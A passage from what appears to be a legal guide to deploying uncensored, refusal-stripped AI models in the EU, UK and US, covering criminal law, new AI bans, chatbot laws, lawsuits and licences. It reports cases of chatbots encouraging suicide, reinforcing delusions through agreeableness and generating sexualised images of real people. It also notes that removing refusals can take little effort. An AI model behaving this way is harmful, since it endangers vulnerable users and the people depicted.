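None of the new rules on sexual images clearly covers a written story. But in the US, text alone can be obscene, and selling or sending obscene writing over the internet is a federal crime. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), the Fifth Circuit upheld most of the convictions of a Texas man whose website published stories about the sexual abuse of children. *Stanley* protects someone who writes a similar story and keeps it at home, but not a deployer whose server sends such stories to paying users. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the deployer knew what kind of material it was.

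UK law is stricter about some practical instructions. It is an offence to possess written guidance on sexually abusing children, and the Crime and Policing Act extends this offence to guidance on making abuse images. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is also an offence to record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, and curiosity is not necessarily one. A user who saves a chatbot's bomb-making instructions could therefore commit an offence.

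In fraud and threat offences, the crime is usually using the text rather than writing it. Sending an ex-partner a frightening message may be unlawful even though drafting the same words for a novel is lawful. Whether a person or a model wrote the words generally makes no difference.

These offences usually require knowledge or intent, so they are difficult to apply when a model produces illegal material that nobody asked for. A user who deletes the material immediately is in a much better legal position than one who saves it. Repeated complaints about the same output make it harder for the operator to claim ignorance.

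### Offering a model in the EU

The law changes most when someone lets other people use a model. The EU tightened its rules in 2026 after a scandal in which people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and children (BEUC, *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*). The resulting regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*), and its two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*).

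The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban two kinds of AI system. The first generates realistic intimate images, video, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The second generates child sexual abuse material, which EU law defines mainly in visual terms. A text-only service is probably outside both bans, although "similar material" leaves a little room for argument.

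Each ban applies to a provider if the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaned training data, refusal training, checks on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. A self-hosted server running an uncensored model may have none of these. If it can make images and the deployer offers it to the public, the lack of safeguards can itself make the service illegal.

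The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They don't have to be perfect, but providers must respond to misuse they observe or people report. A provider of a system intended for intimate images of real people also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

The bans do not apply if producing the forbidden material requires "significant technical modification". This exception seems designed to protect developers whose models are safe until someone alters them. But removing refusals can now take little effort, and nobody has settled whether "significant" refers to how much the model changes or how hard the change is to make. If it refers to difficulty, the bans may apply to the developer of an open-weight image model whose refusals are easy to remove.

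It is also unclear whether the bans cover someone who uploads altered weights. They apply to AI systems, and a file of weights without an interface may be only a model. The AI Act also defines supply to the market as part of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who gives a model away. But lawmakers evidently expected the bans to reach some open-source releases, because the Act's discussion of how providers should correct misuse includes them. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices.

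A breach can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepts that the bans are meant to address real harms but criticises lawmakers for rushing them through the wrong process. The digital rights group also objects that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal in the EU.

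The AI Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, as far as technically feasible. The marking duty began on 2 August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

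Marking text is harder than marking an image, because short replies leave little room for a hidden signal and users can rewrite them. Serving software may not add a mark, so a small operator that offers a chatbot under its own name may be in breach without realising it. Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

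### Offering a model in the UK

The Online Safety Act requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that, according to Ofcom, a chatbot is outside the Act if users interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography.

The Act's age-check rules for services that publish or generate their own pornography don't cover text-only content. An erotic chatbot that produces only text and doesn't search the web or let users share anything therefore seems to be outside the Act. An operator that adds explicit pictures needs highly effective age checks. If users can share their characters or conversations, the service probably becomes a user-to-user service, with duties to deal with illegal content and protect children. Small services have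 fewer duties than large ones but no general exemption. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* links the government's reform plans to Ofcom's admission that it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's undressing tool. The Crime and Policing Act now allows ministers to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and AI services. An operator outside the rules today could therefore come under them without a new Act of Parliament. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists a 48-hour deadline for platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent.

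It is less clear whether supplying an unsafe chatbot is itself a crime. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes amendments, approved by the House of Lords in March 2026, that would make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The law firm expected opposition from the government, which preferred to regulate chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Anyone who plans to offer an uncensored chatbot in the UK should first check whether the final Act includes such an offence.

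### Offering a model in the United States

The Take It Down Act puts duties on platforms as well as on people who publish images. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to give people a way to report intimate images of themselves published without consent. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules.

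The Act mainly covers platforms that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for user content. A website where people post AI-generated pictures probably qualifies, but a private conversation between one user and a chatbot probably doesn't. A role-play service with a public gallery is harder to classify because the gallery might be only a small part of it. The Act also covers sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent as part of their business.

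State laws on companion chatbots apply more directly to text. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. An operator must tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring at-risk users to crisis services.

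The California law adds protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind them to take a break and tell them that it isn't human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that never asks about age may be able to claim that it didn't know a user was a minor, though complaints or the user's messages could undermine that claim.

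New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Neither law exempts small operators, so an individual who rents a server and offers a companion to people in California can have the same basic duties as a large company. An operator can't rely on an uncensored model to detect a crisis and change how it responds, but a guard that checks each message for signs of self-harm would help.

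Many states also require age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material that is harmful to minors. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version, which applies when such material makes up more than a third of a site. It is unsettled how to count material on a chatbot service, where each conversation is private and doesn't exist until the user starts it.

### Why frontier-model laws rarely apply

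California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on the companies that train the largest AI models, rather than on everyone who releases or serves a powerful model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar approach.

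Training the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of California's threshold. A small business that downloads and serves the model hasn't trained it. Even if the business used a larger model, its revenue would be too low for the heaviest duties to apply.

It is unclear whether SB 53 applies to a hobbyist who slightly retrains a very large open-weight model. The law counts computing from the original training run as well as later modifications, so someone could argue that retraining a model above the threshold makes the hobbyist a frontier developer with the lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report. This seems an odd reading of a law aimed at companies that build frontier models, but the law does not clearly rule it out.

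A state may therefore require a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, but place no duty under the same law on someone who removes the model's refusals and puts it online. That person may still have to follow laws on companion chatbots, obscenity and intimate images, which apply regardless of how much computing the model took to train.

### A private user

It is generally lawful in the EU, the UK and the US for a novelist to download an uncensored text model, run it on a server closed to other machines and use it to write explicit stories about adults. The novelist has no labelling duty under the AI Act for a private draft, and the Online Safety Act doesn't apply because the novelist isn't providing a service to other people.

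If the novelist then connects an image generator and makes a nude picture of a neighbour, the legal position changes even if the server stays closed. In the UK, creating the picture without the neighbour's consent is a crime. In the US, creating it may be a crime in some states, and it becomes a federal matter if the novelist posts the picture or threatens to. In the EU, whether creating it is a crime depends on the country.

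If a network setting accidentally exposes the novelist's server and strangers use it to make criminal material, the novelist has probably not committed the same crime, because most of these offences require knowledge or intent. But investigators might seize the computer before they learn who was responsible.

### A company's internal assistant

Suppose a company of 200 people runs an uncensored model to summarise harassment complaints, because an ordinary model sometimes refuses to repeat abusive language. Only employees can use it. The company is a deployer under the AI Act. It may also be a provider if it developed the system and put it into service under its own name for its own use.

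The company must support its staff in learning how to use AI, though the 2026 amendment makes clear that it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Employees probably know that the assistant is AI, so the duty to tell them matters little. The marking duty has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. It is unclear whether a summary qualifies, since it keeps the complaint's meaning but replaces most of its words.

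The new EU bans shouldn't affect ordinary use. A deployer breaks them only by using a system in order to produce the forbidden material, and the regulation expressly excludes accidental generation and lawful uses of poorly safeguarded systems.

Its position would change if managers used the assistant to rank employees or decide whom to dismiss. The AI Act treats many such uses as high-risk and sets detailed rules for them, including rules on human oversight and record-keeping. The 2026 amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027.

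Most American and British rules on chatbots don't cover a company's internal assistant. California's companion chatbot law exempts tools that a company uses only for internal purposes or productivity, and the Online Safety Act exempts internal business services. The Take It Down Act's platform duties apply only to services open to the public. Ordinary criminal law still applies to an employee who uses the assistant to write a threat and sends it.

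The company would need to be more careful if it generated illegal examples to test a filter. Writing insults is usually lawful, but creating sexual images of children for a test could be a serious crime. The EU regulation does not rule out legitimate testing of a system's compliance where national law recognises a defence. A private company can't assume that good intentions are a defence, and should get legal advice before producing any such image.

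### A public role-play application

The third deployer is a two-person business that sells role-play with an uncensored text model to adults in all three places. It runs the model on rented hardware, and at first each customer talks only to the model. In the EU, the business is the provider of the application even though it downloaded the weights from someone else. It must tell customers that the characters are AI and mark the generated text. Cooley notes that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so the business can't avoid these duties by running its server in another country.

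In the UK, the text-only version may be outside the Online Safety Act. In California and New York, the business needs a procedure for handling self-harm and suicide because its characters can sustain relationships with users. US obscenity law also covers what the model writes. Explicit fiction about adults will often be lawful, but a business with customers in every state can't rely on that, because a local jury applies the standards of its own community.

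Letting customers publish their characters for others to use is a popular feature, but it would greatly increase the legal risk. The service would probably become a user-to-user service in the UK. It may also become a covered platform under the Take It Down Act if sharing becomes its main function.

If the business adds an image generator, it needs to prevent sexual images of children and intimate images of real people from the day the generator launches. If the image model has no refusal training, the business would have to block uploaded photographs of real people, check prompts and results, and respond to reports. Without those safeguards, it could break the EU bans even if it never intended anyone to make such images. In the UK, it could commit the section 99 offence if a reasonable person would think it had supplied a tool for making fake intimate images, unless it could prove that it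 took all reasonable steps to prevent their creation without consent.

Age checks are the hardest choice for a business of this size. Some jurisdictions may not require them for text, and customers may dislike showing identification to a site where they share their fantasies. But without age checks, the business will struggle to protect children from sexual conversations. If an outside company confirmed only that each customer is an adult, the business would not have to store identity documents beside private chats.

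## Civil liability, licence terms and reputational damage

The two people who sell role-play could follow every rule on age checks, labels and illegal images and still lose their business to a lawsuit. In a civil case, someone who says the service harmed them asks a court to award money or order the operator to change something. The table outlines five such claims in the United States, where most of the leading chatbot cases are, though details vary by state.

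| Claim | What the claimant must show | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator had a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm | Proving that the text caused the harm |
| Defective product | The design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and this caused harm | Showing that a chatbot is a product and that the defect isn't just its words |
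| Defamation | The operator published a false, damaging statement of fact about the claimant and was at fault | Finding a reader who believed it |
| Privacy | The operator wrongly collected, disclosed or failed to protect personal information | Showing concrete harm |
| Consumer protection | The business misled customers or treated them unfairly | Varies, but a state can often sue without an injured customer |

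Choosing an uncensored model isn't enough for any of these claims. It matters mainly as evidence of what the operator should have expected.

### Negligence

If a customer in crisis tells one of the business's characters about a plan to die, and the character encourages it, the family would argue that the owners picked a model because it seldom refuses and ran it without a guard although free ones exist. The lack of a guard is probably more damaging, because an adult fiction service has a lawful reason to want fewer refusals, but it is hard to think of a good reason not to check for suicidal messages.

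The owners would probably dispute causation. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide or crime, because that person's own decision comes between the carelessness and the harm. OpenAI makes a related argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A small operator who keeps no chat logs could argue the same, perhaps with more justification, but a claimant might reply that the operator chose not to look. It is unsettled how closely an operator must monitor use of the model.

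A deployer is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a higher court seems unlikely to accept that argument.

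### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is a service where people talk to chatbot characters, most of them made by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google. She blamed long and intimate conversations with the characters for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

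In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The company had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what the characters wrote, but the judge declined to treat the output as speech at that stage. The judge also let the product claims continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas the characters expressed. Someone suing a self-hosted service could likewise challenge design decisions, such as leaving out an age check, a filter or a way to report a character, without asking the court to judge the content of a story.

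The parties then settled. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The claims against Google also survived, partly because Garcia alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app. A company that publishes open weights and doesn't know about an app built on them has a much better defence, so the deployer may be the only defendant a family can realistically sue.

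Families are suing OpenAI in San Francisco to hold it responsible for self-harm and suicides, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three new cases in October 2026 that accuse OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

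The arguments about age checks, warnings and filters also apply to self-hosted models, because deployers make those decisions too. Arguments about what the company knew apply less well, because OpenAI has account histories and staff who study misuse, while a hobbyist may have neither. A claim that the developer trained a model to be too agreeable would apply more to whoever altered the weights than to a deployer who only downloaded them. Someone who runs a model only for themselves has no customers to injure, though a person they defame or threaten with its output can still sue.

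In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into a paid product is still liable for the software's defects. A role-play business could therefore be liable for a flaw in weights that a hobbyist gave away. UK product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover downloaded software.

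### Defamation

Ordinary models also invent damaging statements about real people. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Robby Starbuck is suing Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit. The judge called it a new frontier for defamation law but applied ordinary precedents at this stage. The ruling means only that Starbuck's allegations would support a claim if true.

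OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025. A Georgia judge noted that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that the journalist who received the false statement hadn't believed it. Similar warnings would also help a self-hosted service, as would an obviously fictional setting.

Removing refusals may make a model more likely to write a vicious story about a named person, even if it doesn't make the model less accurate. A guard model won't reliably catch such stories, because the text alone doesn't show whether an accusation is true. Fault becomes easier to prove after a complaint. If a teacher tells the operator that the chatbot calls them an abuser, and the operator does nothing, the next false statement no longer looks like an accident. Any operator who controls the server can block the teacher's name, although this is a crude fix.

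### Privacy and consumer protection

People tell an uncensored companion chatbot things they wouldn't tell a customer-service bot, so a leak of its chats can do more harm. Customers could argue that the operator failed to protect their chats, although American courts often require proof of concrete harm. European data protection law allows claims for distress, and regulators can act without a claimant. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because its age checks were inadequate.

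When a business fails, its users' chats can also be sold. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general asked a bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company could sell its data.

Operators who hope to limit such claims through their terms of use have to make those terms visible to customers. A California judge refused to move a privacy suit against xAI to Texas because Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms requiring suits to be heard there, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. A small service that links to its terms only in the footer could have the same problem.

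Consumer protection law lets states sue over how a company presents and designs its product. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the states' approach with the one that won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

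A service openly advertised as uncensored and adults-only is less likely to mislead people than one advertised as safe that runs no moderation. The uncensored service could still treat customers unfairly, for example by letting a character pressure a distressed person to keep paying. An operator who tells customers that nobody keeps their chats, but leaves a detailed debugging log switched on, has also made a false statement about privacy to all of them.

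### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a forum usually isn't liable for its users' posts. The exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

The dispute over chatbots under Section 230 is about who provided the words. The law defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. This definition seems to fit the company behind a chatbot better than anyone else, because the chatbot writes sentences that may appear in no document and that the user didn't supply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the law's protection. A company could still argue that its model only recombines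 what other people wrote, in response to a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites.

It still seems to be an open question whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. Character Technologies didn't rely on it when asking the judge to dismiss Garcia's case, while OpenAI has listed it among its defences in one of the death cases. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies responsible.

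Section 230 protection is much stronger for material that other people made. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed claims over fraudulent apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs could amend them. On the role-play site, Section 230 might therefore cover a character description that a customer wrote and published, but not the replies the model then generates as that character for other customers. An operator who picks a model for its explicit output, writes the system prompt and advertises the results has contributed even more to the text.

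A good defence may also take years to succeed. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a company that loses the argument early can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services large and small will have to fight long, expensive cases before getting them dismissed. Many small deployers would run out of money before reaching that point.

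### What licences require

The company or hobbyist that released a model can also have a claim, even if nobody was hurt. Lin and colleagues checked the licences of 98 uncensored models they found used by 52 websites.

| Commercial use | Examples of licences | Uncensored models | Sites using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | MIT, Apache 2.0 | 44 | 28 |
| Allowed with conditions | Llama, Gemma and Qwen licences | 21 | 19 |
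| Not allowed | Non-commercial Creative Commons, Mistral's research licence | 25 | 25 |
| Unknown | | 10 | 22 |

The researchers concluded that at least 25.5% of the models (25 of 98) were running in breach of their licences, on 48% of the sites. Their counts add up to 100 models, not 98, and they don't explain the difference, but it barely affects the percentage. A bigger uncertainty is that about 29% of the sites offered free access, which makes a breach less obvious, although a free site can still be commercial if, for instance, it sells advertising.

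The figure also leaves out other kinds of breach, because the researchers checked only whether each licence allowed commercial use. Google's Gemma terms allow commercial use but ban sexual chatbots, so a paid erotic service running an uncensored Gemma model would break the licence but not be counted in the 25.5%. Other conditions are easier to meet, such as keeping a copyright notice, passing the terms on to others or crediting the original developer.

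A model's rights holder can enforce its licence. An altered model may have two or three rights holders with different terms. An uploader can't cancel Meta's conditions by relabelling a Llama model with a more permissive licence. An injured customer normally can't enforce the licence, but could use a breach as evidence that the operator ignored the developer's warnings.

An operator who breaches the model's licence can lose the right to use the model. Meta can end a Llama licence for a breach, and the user must then delete the model. Recent non-commercial Creative Commons licences end automatically after a breach, but the permission returns if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it. The Llama licences also require users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues Meta over their use of the model, which could cost far more than a licence fee.

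It is less clear how much an owner could recover in court. Training produces weights automatically, so copyright may not protect them. The licence would then work only as a contract, and an owner would struggle to enforce it against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to its terms. For most small operators, the more likely problem is that an investor or business customer asks about the licence and the operator has to replace the model.

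### Three incidents and what they cost

Character.AI's collapse looks like the clearest warning to anyone running a companion service. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that its characters encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual conduct. The company responded by adding filters and age verification and replacing models that users liked, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. One user complained the new model felt "lobotomized". The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, with debts of more than $50 million according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

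Character.ai's chief executive blamed the company's bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, found that the company's own filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The figures collected in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) support this. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It was losing money even though it was by then retraining open-weight models, the cheaper approach that self-hosted services use, instead of developing its own.

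The bankruptcy may also affect injured families. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets free and clear of claims, so people with claims would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists winning bids of over $32 million for the platform, partly in cash, and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence. The court was due to consider the bids on 7 and 8 December. The platform's buyer will receive adult users' chat histories but no accounts of people under 18. An individual who runs a chatbot without forming a company has no legal separation between the business and their own savings.

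xAI's problem was the sexualised Grok images that prompted the new EU bans. The company's owner, Elon Musk, joined in with the trend around the start of 2026, as described in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then announced blocks on undressing real people. It later sued a user over the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, so xAI did lose access to customers for a while. It also has to keep fighting a proposed class action by women whom the images depicted, after a judge declined to pause it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

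Muah.AI, the erotic role-play service that renamed its two uncensored models, is much closer to a typical self-hosted deployment. In 2024, a hacker took data from the service, including about 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts. Some of the prompts described child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues report that the service bans such prompts and has begun to remove them, but that users disguise them, for example by making an adult character play a "baby daughter". When the researchers studied the service after the leak, its Discord statistics still showed thousands of active users, and memberships cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month.

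These incidents provide little evidence that customers leave a companion service because of harmful output. Some of Character.AI's users were angrier about the new restrictions than about the output. Legal bills, blocked access and pressure from business partners are better documented. Payment processors, for example, quickly forced Civitai to ban models of real people. A bank or retailer might lose more customers if its support chatbot wrote something obscene, because they weren't looking for such content, but this is a prediction. It is also a prediction that insurers will refuse to pay, although Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies.

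### Records that could show reasonable care

An operator accused of carelessness needs to show what they did before the harm occurred, so a safety policy written after they are sued does little to help them.

| Record | What to keep | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | The exact file, where it came from, its licence and any known alterations | The operator knew what was running |
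| Test results | Tests of the whole server, including failures and what changed afterwards | The operator looked for foreseeable harm |
| Moderation settings | Guard version, thresholds, and the date and reason for each change | The checks were on at the time |
| Age checks | The method, date and result, without copies of identity documents | The operator tried to keep children out |
| Complaints | When each one arrived, what the operator decided and how long it took | The operator acted on warnings |
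| Incident response | Who did what and when, and the later fix | The operator limited the damage |

Records of complaints and age checks are probably the most useful. Garcia's lawyers attacked the lack of age confirmation, and an operator's response to a complaint can determine whether a false statement looks like an accident. Keeping test results and guard thresholds is sensible by analogy with other negligence cases, but no court appears to have tested their value in a case about a self-hosted uncensored model.

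Good records can also hurt the operator. If a test shows that a companion chatbot encourages self-harm in 5% of relevant conversations and the operator launches it anyway, the records prove that the operator knew about the problem. If the operator fixes the problem and tests again, the same records will be some of its best evidence.

Deleting blocked messages after a short period protects customers' privacy, but American courts generally require an operator who expects a lawsuit to keep anything relevant, and can penalise the operator for destroying it. The operator should therefore be able to stop automatic deletion for one account without saving everyone else's chats.
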